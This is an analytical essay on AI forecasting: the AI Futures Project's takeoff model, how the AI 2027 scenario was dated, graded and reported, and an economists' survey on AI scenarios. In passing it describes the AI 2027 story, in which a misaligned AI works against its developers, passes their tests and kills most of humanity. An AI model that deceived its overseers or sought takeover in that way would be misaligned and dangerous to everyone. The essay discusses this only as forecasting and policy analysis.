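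The conditional forecast is the right one for the people who would impose the slowdown, just as climate negotiators need separate results for each policy. Lifland and colleagues address these people directly in their November update, which calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. But the condition means that the forecast can't always be tested. If companies pause in early 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appears, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecasters were right about what would have happened without the pause.

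### Other estimates of the research loop

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the loop's strength differently. They asked what would happen once AI systems could fully automate AI research, if they could improve software but had no additional computing power. They too simulated many combinations of uncertain parameters. They estimated about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

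Their 60% and Lifland's 30% for superintelligence within a year are probabilities of different events, so a forecaster could consistently hold both views. The figures don't show that they thought fast takeoff twice as likely as he did. Lifland measures the time from automated coding, which comes before full automation of research, to superintelligence, which might require much more than three years of ordinary progress. He also allows for new computers.

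More basically, the two forecasts rely on different evidence. Davidson and Houlden relied mainly on how quickly researchers have reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. The AI Futures Project thinks research taste would drive a self-sustaining loop, but it could estimate only indirectly how quickly AI systems improve at taste, from how fast they have moved through the human range on other measures. Efficiency has the better historical record, but past gains came from human researchers, and taste is closer to the disputed mechanism.

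Davidson also made a simpler model, which Lifland and colleagues used in November. It predicts superintelligence in around a year *if* software improvements alone can sustain the loop. Because the forecast is conditional, someone who gives that condition only a 40% chance can't use its date as their median.

### Can anyone check the weights?

In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) object that the field has no stock of resolved forecasts for measuring its forecasters' calibration, and that no independent party has validated its influential models. They want planners to use the forecasts to organise scenarios, much as a defence ministry plans for a crisis over Taiwan without waiting for agreement on its odds.

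Ice-sheet experts could be tested on questions with known answers, but nobody has a record of past takeoffs. People's forecasts also seem to depend on when they are asked. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) compared their own medians with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then corrected the comparison after a more careful look and said their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

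The AI Futures Project concedes that only some of its parameter values rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". Kokotajlo doesn't trust the model much on timelines, and he trusts it even less on takeoff. He defends it on the grounds that he knows of no single method he trusts more. Any forecaster has to weigh the same considerations somehow, and a model at least lets other people see and change the assumptions.

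That is a good reason to publish the model, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate. Simulation accounts for uncertainty about the parameters in one set of equations, and the project's history suggests that the choice of equations matters at least as much. Its December 2025 model forecast full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model, mostly because of changes to the modelling. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before full automation, partly because the old model had left out diminishing returns and contained a bug. Eleven months later, METR's report suggested that the new model's estimate of this speedup was too low.

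Lifland's adjustment for unknown mistakes has a similarly mixed record. Moving the automated coder's forecast date later looked wise in December 2025, so he did it again, but the November evidence suggests that the model's dates were already too late. Unknown mistakes can make a forecast too early or too late, and one apparent success is a poor reason to expect the next mistake to be in the same direction.

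These examples also show that a record can sometimes bear on the weights, so the objection goes too far if it means that none ever can. The model predicted how much AI would be speeding up research by November 2026, and METR's estimate fell where the model had put less than 4% of the probability. A miss that large within three months is a reason to widen the distribution as well as move it earlier, although a good forecaster will sometimes see 4% events, and Mowshowitz argues in *AI #194* that one missed date shouldn't discredit a well-calibrated distribution.

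Checks like this work best for the period before full automation, when forecasters can measure how much AI speeds up human researchers and compare the result with their forecast from the year before. The ratio b describes what happens after full automation, so anyone estimating it before then has to assume that AI's research taste will keep improving at the rate inferred from an earlier period.

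## AI 2027: one detailed scenario and the forecasts behind it

The AI Futures Project is better known for its scenario, *AI 2027*, than for its model. In the scenario, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a fast takeoff in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. They also published probability forecasts that gave a range of dates, but newspapers mostly reported the year in the title.

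### What the authors published

AI 2027 appeared on 3 April 2025 and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In early 2026, its AI systems help it improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without them. In early 2027, they come close to automating coding, and China steals the company's leading system. For the rest of the year, better AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

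AI 2027 splits into two endings late in 2027, when OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system is working against them and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to continue. In the "race" ending they continue, and in 2030 the AI systems kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending they switch to a safer design and people stay in control. The authors wrote the race ending because it seemed most plausible to them, and they don't recommend the slowdown ending as a plan.

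The AI 2027 team wrote the story one period at a time, then scrapped the whole draft and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. Separate documents covered computing power, dates, takeoff speed, security and the goals AI systems might have. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the story used the computing forecasts directly. He says the forecasts of dates and takeoff speed mainly explained the team's reasoning, because changing the story's dates would have taken so much work.

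*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, which the AI 2027 scenario places in 2027. These forecasts are adjusted for what the paper's models left out.

| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Three forecasters at the firm FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

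All three medians are later than the story's date. That date is based on the views of Kokotajlo, the lead author, whose own median isn't in the table.

### Why the story kept 2027

Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which the authors define as AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was 2027 when they began the first draft in January 2024. It moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, and Lifland's was 2031 by April. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, explains in the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that the story was not updated because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode (the year he thought most likely) and because it "would be annoying to change".

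The mode can come before the median because the distribution of arrival dates has a long tail of later years. As of April 2025, AGI could arrive at most about two years before 2027, but it could arrive decades after. The table gives invented probabilities for two forecasters whose medians match Kokotajlo's and Lifland's.

| Year of arrival | Faster forecaster | Running total | Slower forecaster | Running total |
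|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 12% | 16% | 8% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 36% | 12% | 22% |
| 2028 | 16% | 52% | 11% | 33% |
| 2029 | 11% | 63% | 8% | 41% |
| 2030 | 8% | 71% | 7% | 48% |
| 2031 | 5% | 76% | 6% | 54% |
| 2032–2035 | 10% | 86% | 16% | 70% |
| After 2035, or never | 14% | 100% | 30% | 100% |

Both forecasters think 2027 is the most likely single year, but one's median falls in 2028 and the other's in 2031. Even the earlier forecast gives 2027 only a 20% chance and a later date a much better than even chance. A scenario set in 2027 therefore omits the three-year gap between the medians and nearly all of the uncertainty in the later forecast.

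Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a 20% chance that events move at least that fast. This is close to the slower forecaster's 22% by the end of 2027. But a note inside the story calls the progress it describes over 2027 "roughly our median guess", apparently referring to the speed of takeoff rather than the date, and the introduction calls the scenario a "best guess". A reader could therefore take the story as the authors' mode, their median or a fast case, depending on the passage.

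The scenario also stayed the same when the forecasts changed. In May 2025, a month after publication, Lifland revised his two models in response to criticism, which pushed back their median dates for a superhuman coder by two years, to 2029 and 2030.

### The delay in the newspapers

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the story and that he now expected AGI around 2030. The authors added a note to the story's introduction explaining that 2027 had been their mode and their medians were somewhat later. At the end of December they released the AI Futures Model, which gave later dates for full coding automation. The *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

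Several newspapers compared the old mode with a median-parameter run that they presented as Kokotajlo's view. The AI Futures Project pointed out that the run used Lifland's parameters, which the website displayed by default. The *Washington Post* also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians. Some of the coverage implied that the authors had originally been confident of 2027.

Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of the year. Measuring from the mode of 2027 instead gives about three and a half years, but roughly one year of that comes from comparing a mode with a median. The same comparison for the faster forecaster in the table would show a one-year delay even if that forecaster hadn't changed any probabilities.

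The project published the authors' earlier medians for AGI to show what had changed.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | No record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
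| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The oldest figures are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070, for example, is a guess based on the 30% chance he had given to human-level AI by 2040. Even so, the table shows that the delay was small compared with the earlier changes. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was less than two years later than it had been in 2021, and Lifland's was about where it had been in mid-2024. Kokotajlo's median had moved about 20 years earlier during 2020, and Lifland's had moved 12 years earlier between July 2022 and January 2024. During 2026, both men moved their forecasts for automated coding earlier again.

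The AI Futures Project emailed each publication. Only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong with its article, according to a comment on the forum copy of the project's correction. The newspapers did make mistakes, but the title "AI 2027" contains a year that most readers would take for the central estimate. A footnote explained from the start what kind of estimate it was, but the project didn't add the explanation to the main text until nearly eight months later. A title such as "AI 2027: a fast case" would have prevented much of the confusion.

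### Making critics name the step they reject

Lifland thinks people had talked vaguely about AI takeover without working through how it might happen. A concrete story gives others something to start from, because they can point to an event and say it wouldn't happen. It also reaches people who would never finish an abstract argument. Alexander hoped that even readers who rejected the dates would start "talking specifics about why they disagree".

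*My AI Predictions for 2027* gives rival forecasts from a critic who thought the AI 2027 scenario was "way off" and decided that being right wouldn't count unless the predictions were made publicly beforehand.

In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, forecasters at FutureSearch, which had supplied forecasts for the project, roughly accepted Lifland and Jurkovic's date for an AI that could do well, in a controlled test, on realistic coding tasks that take a skilled person about eight hours. They doubted that such a system would be close to doing all of a leading company's coding. Lifland and Jurkovic had split the remaining progress into parts and asked how many months each would need at the 2024 rate. For learning to work without ready-made feedback, Lifland's median was 6 months and FutureSearch's was about 18. For handling large, complicated codebases, Lifland's was 3 months and FutureSearch's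 was 11. FutureSearch was more optimistic than Lifland about AI learning to carry out longer tasks, at about 13 months against his 18.

This disagreement is much more useful than one between "2030" and "2033", because researchers can study how well AI works without feedback. The forecast document made it possible by breaking the problem into parts and putting a number on each. FutureSearch could have named the same step if the story had a different plot or didn't exist.

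While writing the story, the authors found a problem that the forecasts hadn't revealed. They tried for some time to write a good ending that would still work if making AI safe took much longer than two or three months, but they couldn't find one with believable international politics. Even the slowdown ending they published depends partly on luck. Lifland counts finding this problem as a valuable result of the exercise. Their failure is weak evidence about the world, since other writers might have succeeded, but it identifies an assumption that more optimistic forecasters need to defend.

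### Plausible steps and an implausible whole

Every detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written, as Lifland accepts, although detail can make readers think it more likely. AI 2027 gives its misaligned AI a particular set of goals, and Lifland recalls putting the chance of those goals at perhaps 10% or 20%. If that chance was 15%, takeoff had a 20% chance of starting in 2027, and China had a 50% chance of stealing the leading system in time, the chance of all three would be only 1.5%, assuming they are independent.

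Lifland replies that the authors aimed to get the most important points right, such as misalignment and government involvement, and then had to fill in details they knew were each unlikely. This is a fair defence, because some unlikely set of details has to come true. For example, AI could be very likely to end up with goals its makers didn't intend, even though each particular goal is improbable. However, readers need to know which parts of the story the authors consider likely and which they chose only to complete it, and printing odds beside the main turning points would have made this clear.

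Choosing the most likely event at each point creates a different problem. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely event will never include it, but it has about a 67% chance of happening at least once in three years. The authors tried to allow for this, and he thinks they probably should have included more surprises, although critics could have picked out each one as absurd.

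The same habit can make a story too fast. Suppose a story has four consecutive steps, and each independently has a 50% chance of taking 3 months, a 30% chance of taking 6 and a 20% chance of taking 18. If the writer gives every step its most likely length, the story takes 12 months. But all four steps take 3 months only about 6% of the time, and the median total is 27 months. A story in which every step takes its most likely time is therefore a poor guide to how long the whole sequence will take. This doesn't prove that 2027 was too early, because AI 2027 took its date from Kokotajlo's overall median rather than by adding up steps.

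Forecasters usually deal with these problems by publishing several scenarios. *AI 2027* has two endings, partly because its authors worried that a single one would make them look too confident. But both endings follow the same events until late 2027, so they show uncertainty about whether people keep control and almost none about when takeoff begins. A second story set in 2031, near Lifland's median, would have done more to prevent the newspapers' mistake.

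A fast case is still worth writing about. Alexander said the authors did not "feel safe ruling out" such a case, and a government might need to prepare for a 20% chance of superintelligence within three years even if it expects a later date. The builders of a power station on the California coast plan for a high sea level for the same reason, but they know they are using an extreme projection.

### Grading the story

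David Aikman objected that central bank scenarios can't be tested if they come without probabilities. *AI 2027* is easier to check than most scenarios because it includes dated figures for benchmarks, revenue and computing power. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares these figures with what happened and estimates a pace of progress for each, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

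Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as AI 2027 predicted. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

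To turn the pace into a date, the authors stretch the story's calendar. The story reaches the start of takeoff 21 months after publication, so at 65% of the pace it would take

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months

which is about the end of 2027. Takeoff would then finish in mid-2029. The authors expected the growth of computing power and research staff to slow, and after allowing for this with their model they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

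The 65% depends heavily on how the authors combined the predictions. They averaged by category and got between 58% and 66%. Taking the predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but 7 of the 15 concerned computing power, and the authors didn't want that subject to dominate. Their choice is reasonable, but it could move the start of takeoff by about 11 months, from around May 2027 at 84% to around April 2028 at 58%.

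Some of the individual scores are also hard to interpret. The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the predicted pace by one measure, but at 0.66 times the pace of the authors' original line, which contained an error. The low score for AI's speedup of research came largely from a revised estimate of the starting point, as one of the graders explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts. Suppose the authors had put the speedup at 1.3 in early 2025 and later decided it had been 1.1. If it then rose to 1.3, it would have grown by 0.2 but would show no progress from their original figure.

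By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90% and used 75%, which implied an automated coder in mid-2027. Part of this rise may come from changes to the list of predictions, because they had dropped those for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the poor one for SWE-bench Verified, and those for computing power in late 2025. They also noted a clear miss in the plot, since China had apparently not combined its AI companies into one national project by mid-2026.

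### What a grade leaves untested

The grade measures how fast the world is moving along the scenario's path, so it assumes that the path is right. The sections on 2025 and 2026 mainly extend existing trends, and the fast takeoff comes afterwards. Progress at 75% of the predicted pace would have earned the same grade in August 2026 whether AI was about to take off or would level off before automating research. The authors doubted that the evidence would settle by the end of 2026 whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

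A survey of 421 forecasters supports the same conclusion. In late 2024 and early 2025, they answered defined questions about the coming year, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the results. The median forecasts were very accurate for two benchmarks, but too low by about half for the combined revenue of three AI companies. Those who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so accuracy over one year did little to show which group was right about the longer term.

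The grade also doesn't reflect how confident the authors were. Forecasters often measure this with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2027. The faster forecaster in the earlier table, who gave it 36%, scores 0.13, and the slower one, who gave it 22%, scores 0.05. Somebody who had taken the title as a 90% prediction would score 0.81. All three could have published the same story and received the same 65%, so readers need the separate forecasts to judge whose confidence was justified.

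The story's central claim about danger is harder still to grade. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the AI Futures Project's grading pointed out that nobody can check a model's alignment the way they can check its benchmark scores or its maker's revenue. OpenBrain's researchers have the same difficulty in the story, where the system working against them passes many of its tests.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo used the grade to move his median date for the automated coder only one month earlier than his model's.

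## Economists on AI: overall and scenario-by-scenario forecasts from the same people

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked each respondent for an overall forecast of the U.S. economy, a separate forecast for each of three AI scenarios, and a probability for each scenario. Readers can see how much a contested scenario changes the overall figure and whether each respondent's answers are consistent with one another. *AI 2027* includes one detailed scenario and a set of forecasts, but not what each forecaster expected if its fast takeoff didn't happen.

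### What the survey asked

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments.

The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030. Under slow progress, it is a useful assistant that can review research literature at the level of a capable PhD student and complete about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Under moderate progress, it can complete almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. Under rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and automated researchers do years of work in months or days.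 An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a human professional, but businesses don't have to be using it.

The rapid progress scenario requires AI that can outperform the best human workers by 2030. It doesn't require far superhuman AI or specify how long the final stage of progress takes, so the probability economists gave it is not their probability of a fast takeoff.

On average, economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. The table shows their median forecasts, with the median 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets where the survey asked for them. Labour-force participation, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

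| Economists' forecast | Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 2.0% | 2.0% | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| Moderate progress | 2.6% | 2.8% | 60.7% | 57.0% |
| Rapid progress | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) | 59.3% (54.7–62.3) | 55.0% (45.5–61.0) |
| Overall | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 2.5% (0.4–5.0) | 61.0% (57.3–65.0) | 58.3% (50.0–65.0) |

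Growth of 3.5% would be high for the United States but not unprecedented. The Forecasting Research Institute's shorter summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, notes that the country last grew faster than that over a ten-year period in 1992–2001. It also summarises why the economists expected such powerful AI to raise growth so little. Many pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others expected shortages of energy and chips, or thought that an ageing population and trade wars would offset some of the gains. Some thought rapid progress could reduce growth by causing unrest or war, or by putting many people out of work, which helps to explain why the range under rapid progress starts as low as 1%.

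### How little the rapid scenario adds

Weighting the three medians for 2045–2049 by the average probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 3.5 ≈ 2.6%

which is close to the 2.5% that economists gave as their overall forecast. Without the rapid scenario, and with the other two weights scaled up to total 100%, the result is about 2.4%. The rapid scenario therefore adds about 0.15 percentage points. For 2025–2029 it adds about 0.14.

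The rapid-progress scenario has little effect on the average because economists expect modest growth even with AI that outperforms people at most tasks. If they gave rapid progress a 50% chance, the average would be only about 3.0%, and if they were certain of it, 3.5%. Somebody who accepted their actual probabilities but expected 30% growth under rapid progress, a figure that some economists have discussed, would get an average of 6.3%.

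A second survey shows the same thing. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of experts, asked a shorter version of the same questions. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, but the median overall growth forecast for 2025–2029 was still 2.5%. By the arithmetic above, raising the probability of rapid progress by ten percentage points should add only about 0.1 points to the growth forecast. A reader who followed only the overall forecast could therefore miss a doubling in the probability of rapid progress.

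The scenario forecasts also help estimate how much of a change is due to AI. Karger and colleagues compared forecasts of participation in 2050 under slow and rapid AI progress and found a gap of 4.2 percentage points. In today's population that is about 11 million people, which they rounded down to 10 million lost jobs. They caution that the two scenarios could differ in other ways, so the gap may not be due to AI alone. Even a rough estimate would be impossible from the overall forecast alone, because it already includes some AI progress and a shrinking share of people of working age.

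### Why the medians need not add up

The same calculation works less well for participation in 2050. The weighted average of the three scenarios is 57.6%, but the economists' overall median is 58.3%, higher even than the 58.0% they would get by leaving out rapid progress. This suggests that they forgot to include the rapid scenario but doesn't prove it, because the medians could come out this way even if every economist had been perfectly consistent.

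One reason is that the survey asked each person for medians, and the median of a mixture of scenarios isn't usually the weighted average of their medians. Another is that the median economist may differ from one question to the next. Suppose three economists all expect 2% growth without rapid progress, and each calculates an overall mean correctly.

| Economist | Probability of rapid progress | Growth under rapid progress | Overall growth |
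|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 2.4% |
| B | 40% | 3% | 2.4% |
| C | 40% | 10% | 5.2% |
| Median | 40% | 10% | 2.4% |

The median probability and the median growth under rapid progress imply overall growth of 5.2%, but the median overall forecast is 2.4%. Only economist C holds the combination of beliefs in the bottom row, and C's overall forecast is more than twice the median. Using averages would narrow the gap but not close it. The average overall forecast is 3.3%, while combining the average probability with the average growth under rapid progress gives 3.6%.

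The 0.15 points is therefore only an estimate. To find the real effect, an analyst would have to calculate it for each economist separately and then summarise the results.

### Checking whether each person's answers fit together

An overall forecast should lie between the same person's lowest and highest scenario forecasts, provided the scenarios cover every possibility. An economist who expects growth of 2.0%, 2.8% or 3.5%, depending on the scenario, can't consistently expect 4% overall. The rule holds for medians as well as means, and it was the only one the researchers used to exclude answers from the main results.

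They also looked for other oddities, such as moderate progress having a larger effect than rapid progress, or AI raising growth by 2030 but lowering it by 2050. They invited the experts and superforecasters whose answers had triggered a warning to revise them, but said they could keep any unusual answers they had intended. The revisions made little difference to the results. For example, economists' median growth forecast for 2025–2029 under rapid progress went from 3.5% to 3.3%, and their overall median stayed at 2.5%.

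One of these checks compared each person's overall forecast with the weighted average of their scenario forecasts. The printed formula gives a warning only if the two differ by more than five times the overall forecast. The gap would have to exceed 12.5 percentage points for a growth forecast of 2.5%, and 300 points for a participation forecast of 60%, which is impossible. Unless the formula contains a misprint, this check could hardly ever detect that someone had ignored their own probabilities.

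The rule for removing answers is also lenient. The economist with scenario forecasts of 2.0%, 2.8% and 3.5% could give rapid progress a 14% chance, forecast 3.5% overall and still pass. That overall forecast makes sense only for someone nearly certain of rapid progress. So the checks removed the clearest contradictions, but people who passed may still have weighted the scenarios incorrectly.

Members of the public had no chance to correct their answers, and the main growth chart includes only 261 of the 401, compared with 64 of the 69 economists. *Groupthink*, a blog post drafted with help from AI chatbots, argues that filtering complicated answers this way selects for statistical literacy rather than economic beliefs. This is a reasonable worry about the public's results, since the chart excludes about a third of the public respondents, but it matters much less for the economists.

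### Two ways to combine forecasters

For the main results, the researchers took the median of everyone's 10th percentiles, and did the same for the 50th and 90th. They also combined the forecasts in a way that preserves disagreement, by fitting a curve to each person's three percentiles (a bell curve for growth) and averaging the curves. The result is a mixture distribution whose components are people instead of scenarios.

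The methods can give very different results. Suppose three economists each forecast 2.5% growth, with a range from 1% to 4%, and two others each forecast 10%, with a range from 6% to 14%. Taking medians gives 2.5% with a range from 1% to 4%, the same as if the two optimists had not answered. Averaging the curves gives a range from about 1.4% to 12%, because two-fifths of the probability comes from the optimists' forecasts.

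Karger and colleagues prefer medians for the headline because previous research suggests they may be more accurate. Averaging the curves of several well-calibrated forecasters tends to produce a poorly calibrated distribution. This is a good reason to prefer medians when the aim is one accurate forecast, but medians hide minority views. A planner who wants to know whether any well-informed people expect an extreme outcome should look at the averaged curves.

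For the real economists, the difference is noticeable but much smaller. In the rapid-progress scenario, the 90th percentile for growth in 2045–2049 is 7.0% with the median method and 8.4% with averaged curves.

### How much would knowing the scenario settle?

Economists could be unsure about future growth because they don't know how far AI will advance or because they don't know what else will affect the economy. The researchers split the variance between these two sources, much as Dhar's variance formula does for a mixture of economic stories. They also separated the uncertainty that each economist reported from the disagreement between economists.

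| Source of variance in economists' forecasts | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Differences between scenarios | 5.2% | 5.3% | 3.2% | 3.7% |

If the economists knew today whether rapid AI progress will happen by 2030, the variance of their growth forecasts for that year would fall by only about 5% on average. The standard deviation would fall from 1.49 percentage points to about 1.46. Recessions, wars, changes in immigration and other factors would still make growth hard to forecast.

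The method can also attribute most of the variance to differences between scenarios. In the paper's invented example, two forecasters expect growth of 8% and 6% under rapid progress and 2.0% and 2.4% otherwise, and both are fairly sure of the growth rate within each scenario. Differences between scenarios then account for 89% of the variance. The share is small in the economists' actual forecasts because their growth estimates for the different scenarios were close together and their ranges within each scenario were wide.

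The 5% leaves out the difference between slow and moderate progress. Respondents gave full ranges only for rapid progress and for their overall forecast, so the researchers had to treat slow and moderate progress as a single scenario. Based on the medians in the earlier table, separating the two would raise the share for 2030 growth to about 8 or 9%, which is still small.

The researchers also used the decomposition to respond to Cunningham (2025), who had argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. They concluded that economists disagree mostly about how a given level of AI progress would affect growth. Disagreement about growth within a scenario accounted for 16.1% of the total variance. When they split the 5.2% further, they attributed only 0.3% of the total variance to disagreement about the chance of rapid progress.

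This explains why their growth forecasts differ, but the economists also disagree about how fast AI will progress. A quarter of them gave slow progress a 16.8% chance or less, and a quarter gave it 60% or more. These differences barely affect the variance in growth forecasts because most economists think AI progress makes little difference to growth. If two economists differ by 10 percentage points on the chance of rapid progress, and both think it would add one point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.1 points. If both thought it would add 25 points, their forecasts would differ by 2.5 points.

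The AI experts' forecasts better support the researchers' conclusion. They gave rapid progress an average probability of 16.1%, only slightly higher than the economists did, but their median growth forecast for 2045–2049 under that scenario was 5.3%, compared with the economists' 3.5%. The two groups mostly disagreed about what such AI would do to the economy.

The decomposition also excludes some of the people for whom the rapid scenario matters most. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects growth of around 5% in that scenario, with a standard deviation of 3 points, but forecasts 2.5% overall, with a range of only 1% to 4%. The rapid scenario alone would contribute more than three times the variance implied by the overall range, so no forecast for the other scenarios could make the answers consistent. The decomposition excludes this economist, who allowed for rapid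 progress in the scenario forecasts but not in the overall range.

The researchers removed these economists from this part of the analysis. They made up 11–21% of economists, depending on the question, according to the paper's text, but about 6–16% according to its detailed table. A high probability of rapid progress and a wide range of outcomes both make this problem more likely, so removing these economists probably makes the scenarios look somewhat less important than they are.

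### Does the overall consensus hide uncertainty?

Karger and colleagues say that agreement on the overall forecasts "masks significant uncertainty" about what would happen under rapid progress. The middle half of the economists' overall forecasts for participation in 2050 ran from 55.2% to 60.5%. The middle half of their forecasts under rapid progress ran from 50% to 60%, a range almost twice as wide.

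The pattern is more complicated for the ranges that economists gave around their own forecasts. The table shows the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles, in percentage points, for both ways of combining their forecasts.

| Economists' forecast for 2030 | Overall, medians | Rapid progress, medians | Overall, averaged curves | Rapid progress, averaged curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
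| Participation | 7.7 | 7.6 | 8.3 | 11.3 |

For growth, both methods give a wider range under rapid progress, but for participation, only averaging the curves does. A typical economist seems to have been about as sure of participation under rapid progress as overall, but economists disagreed more about the level. The pattern is the same for 2050, when the range based on medians is 15.0 points overall and 15.5 under rapid progress. Many economists were quite confident in differing forecasts, so it is misleading to say, at least about jobs, that they were much less confident about a world with rapid progress.

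The overall ranges don't hide much either. An economist who gives a range of 0.4% to 5.0% for growth in 2045–2049 already expresses a great deal of uncertainty, and most of it would remain if the rapid-progress scenario were excluded. The standard deviation of the averaged curves is 2.2 points overall and 2.0 without that scenario.

The overall range doesn't show how much of its upper end comes from the rapid-progress scenario. Judging from the percentiles in the first table, growth under rapid progress would exceed 5% roughly a quarter of the time or slightly more. At a weight of 14%, that scenario would account for between a third and two-fifths of the total probability of growth above 5%. A government preparing for very fast growth would want to know this, and can learn it only from the separate forecast.

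### Problems with the scenarios

*Groupthink* objects that all three scenarios are too optimistic, since AI that reviews literature as well as a PhD student sounds more like moderate progress than slow. The labels may have influenced some respondents, but the definitions matter more, and they were the same for everyone.

A more serious problem is that each scenario combines many abilities that may not arrive together. If AI outperforms the best programmers and scientists by 2030 but robots still struggle with housework, respondents have to decide which scenario fits best overall. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people forecasting under rapid progress could therefore imagine different worlds. Some of what they count as disagreement about economics could be disagreement about AI. They think the effect was small because the written explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in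 the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

The survey also asked for the probability that a panel of experts, at the end of 2030, would most often choose each scenario as the best match for the world at that time. A respondent who was 25% sure that AI would meet the rapid description, but thought the panel would judge strictly, could correctly answer 15%. Before answering, respondents saw the average predictions of an earlier group of experts, who had expected 29.8% of such a panel to choose slow progress, 47.9% moderate and 22.3% rapid. The economists' average for moderate progress was 47.4%, almost the same as the earlier group's. If seeing those figures moved respondents' answers closer together, the survey would understate their disagreement about AI.

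The largest problem with the 2050 forecasts is that the scenarios stop at 2030. Suppose AI progress is slow until then but a fast takeoff begins in 2035. That future counts as the slow scenario, although its economy in 2045–2049 might be far stranger than anything in the rapid one. The 2.0% growth forecast under slow progress should therefore allow for everything AI might do in the following 20 years. Even if AI determined growth almost completely, someone who knew the state of AI in 2030 would still know little about growth in 2050. The small differences between the scenarios' 2050 forecasts are thus weak evidence that economists think AI's eventual abilities will matter little.

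### Who answered, and the cap on growth

The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) finished the survey. They then excluded those who didn't meet their criteria, leaving 69. The Forecasting Research Institute describes these 69 as "leading economists", but only two came from the group the researchers had recruited for being well known, and 63% had never published in any of the top five economics journals. About 60% were based in Europe, although the questions were about the United States.

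To correct for this, the researchers gave more weight to experienced economists and to those in North America. The overall growth forecasts stayed at 2.5%, but under rapid progress the median growth forecast for 2045–2049 fell from 4.0% to 3.5%, and the median participation forecast for 2050 fell from 58% to 55%. The rapid-progress forecasts therefore depend much more on who answered than the overall growth forecast does. Weighting also can't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as a greater interest in AI among people willing to spend eight hours on a survey about it.

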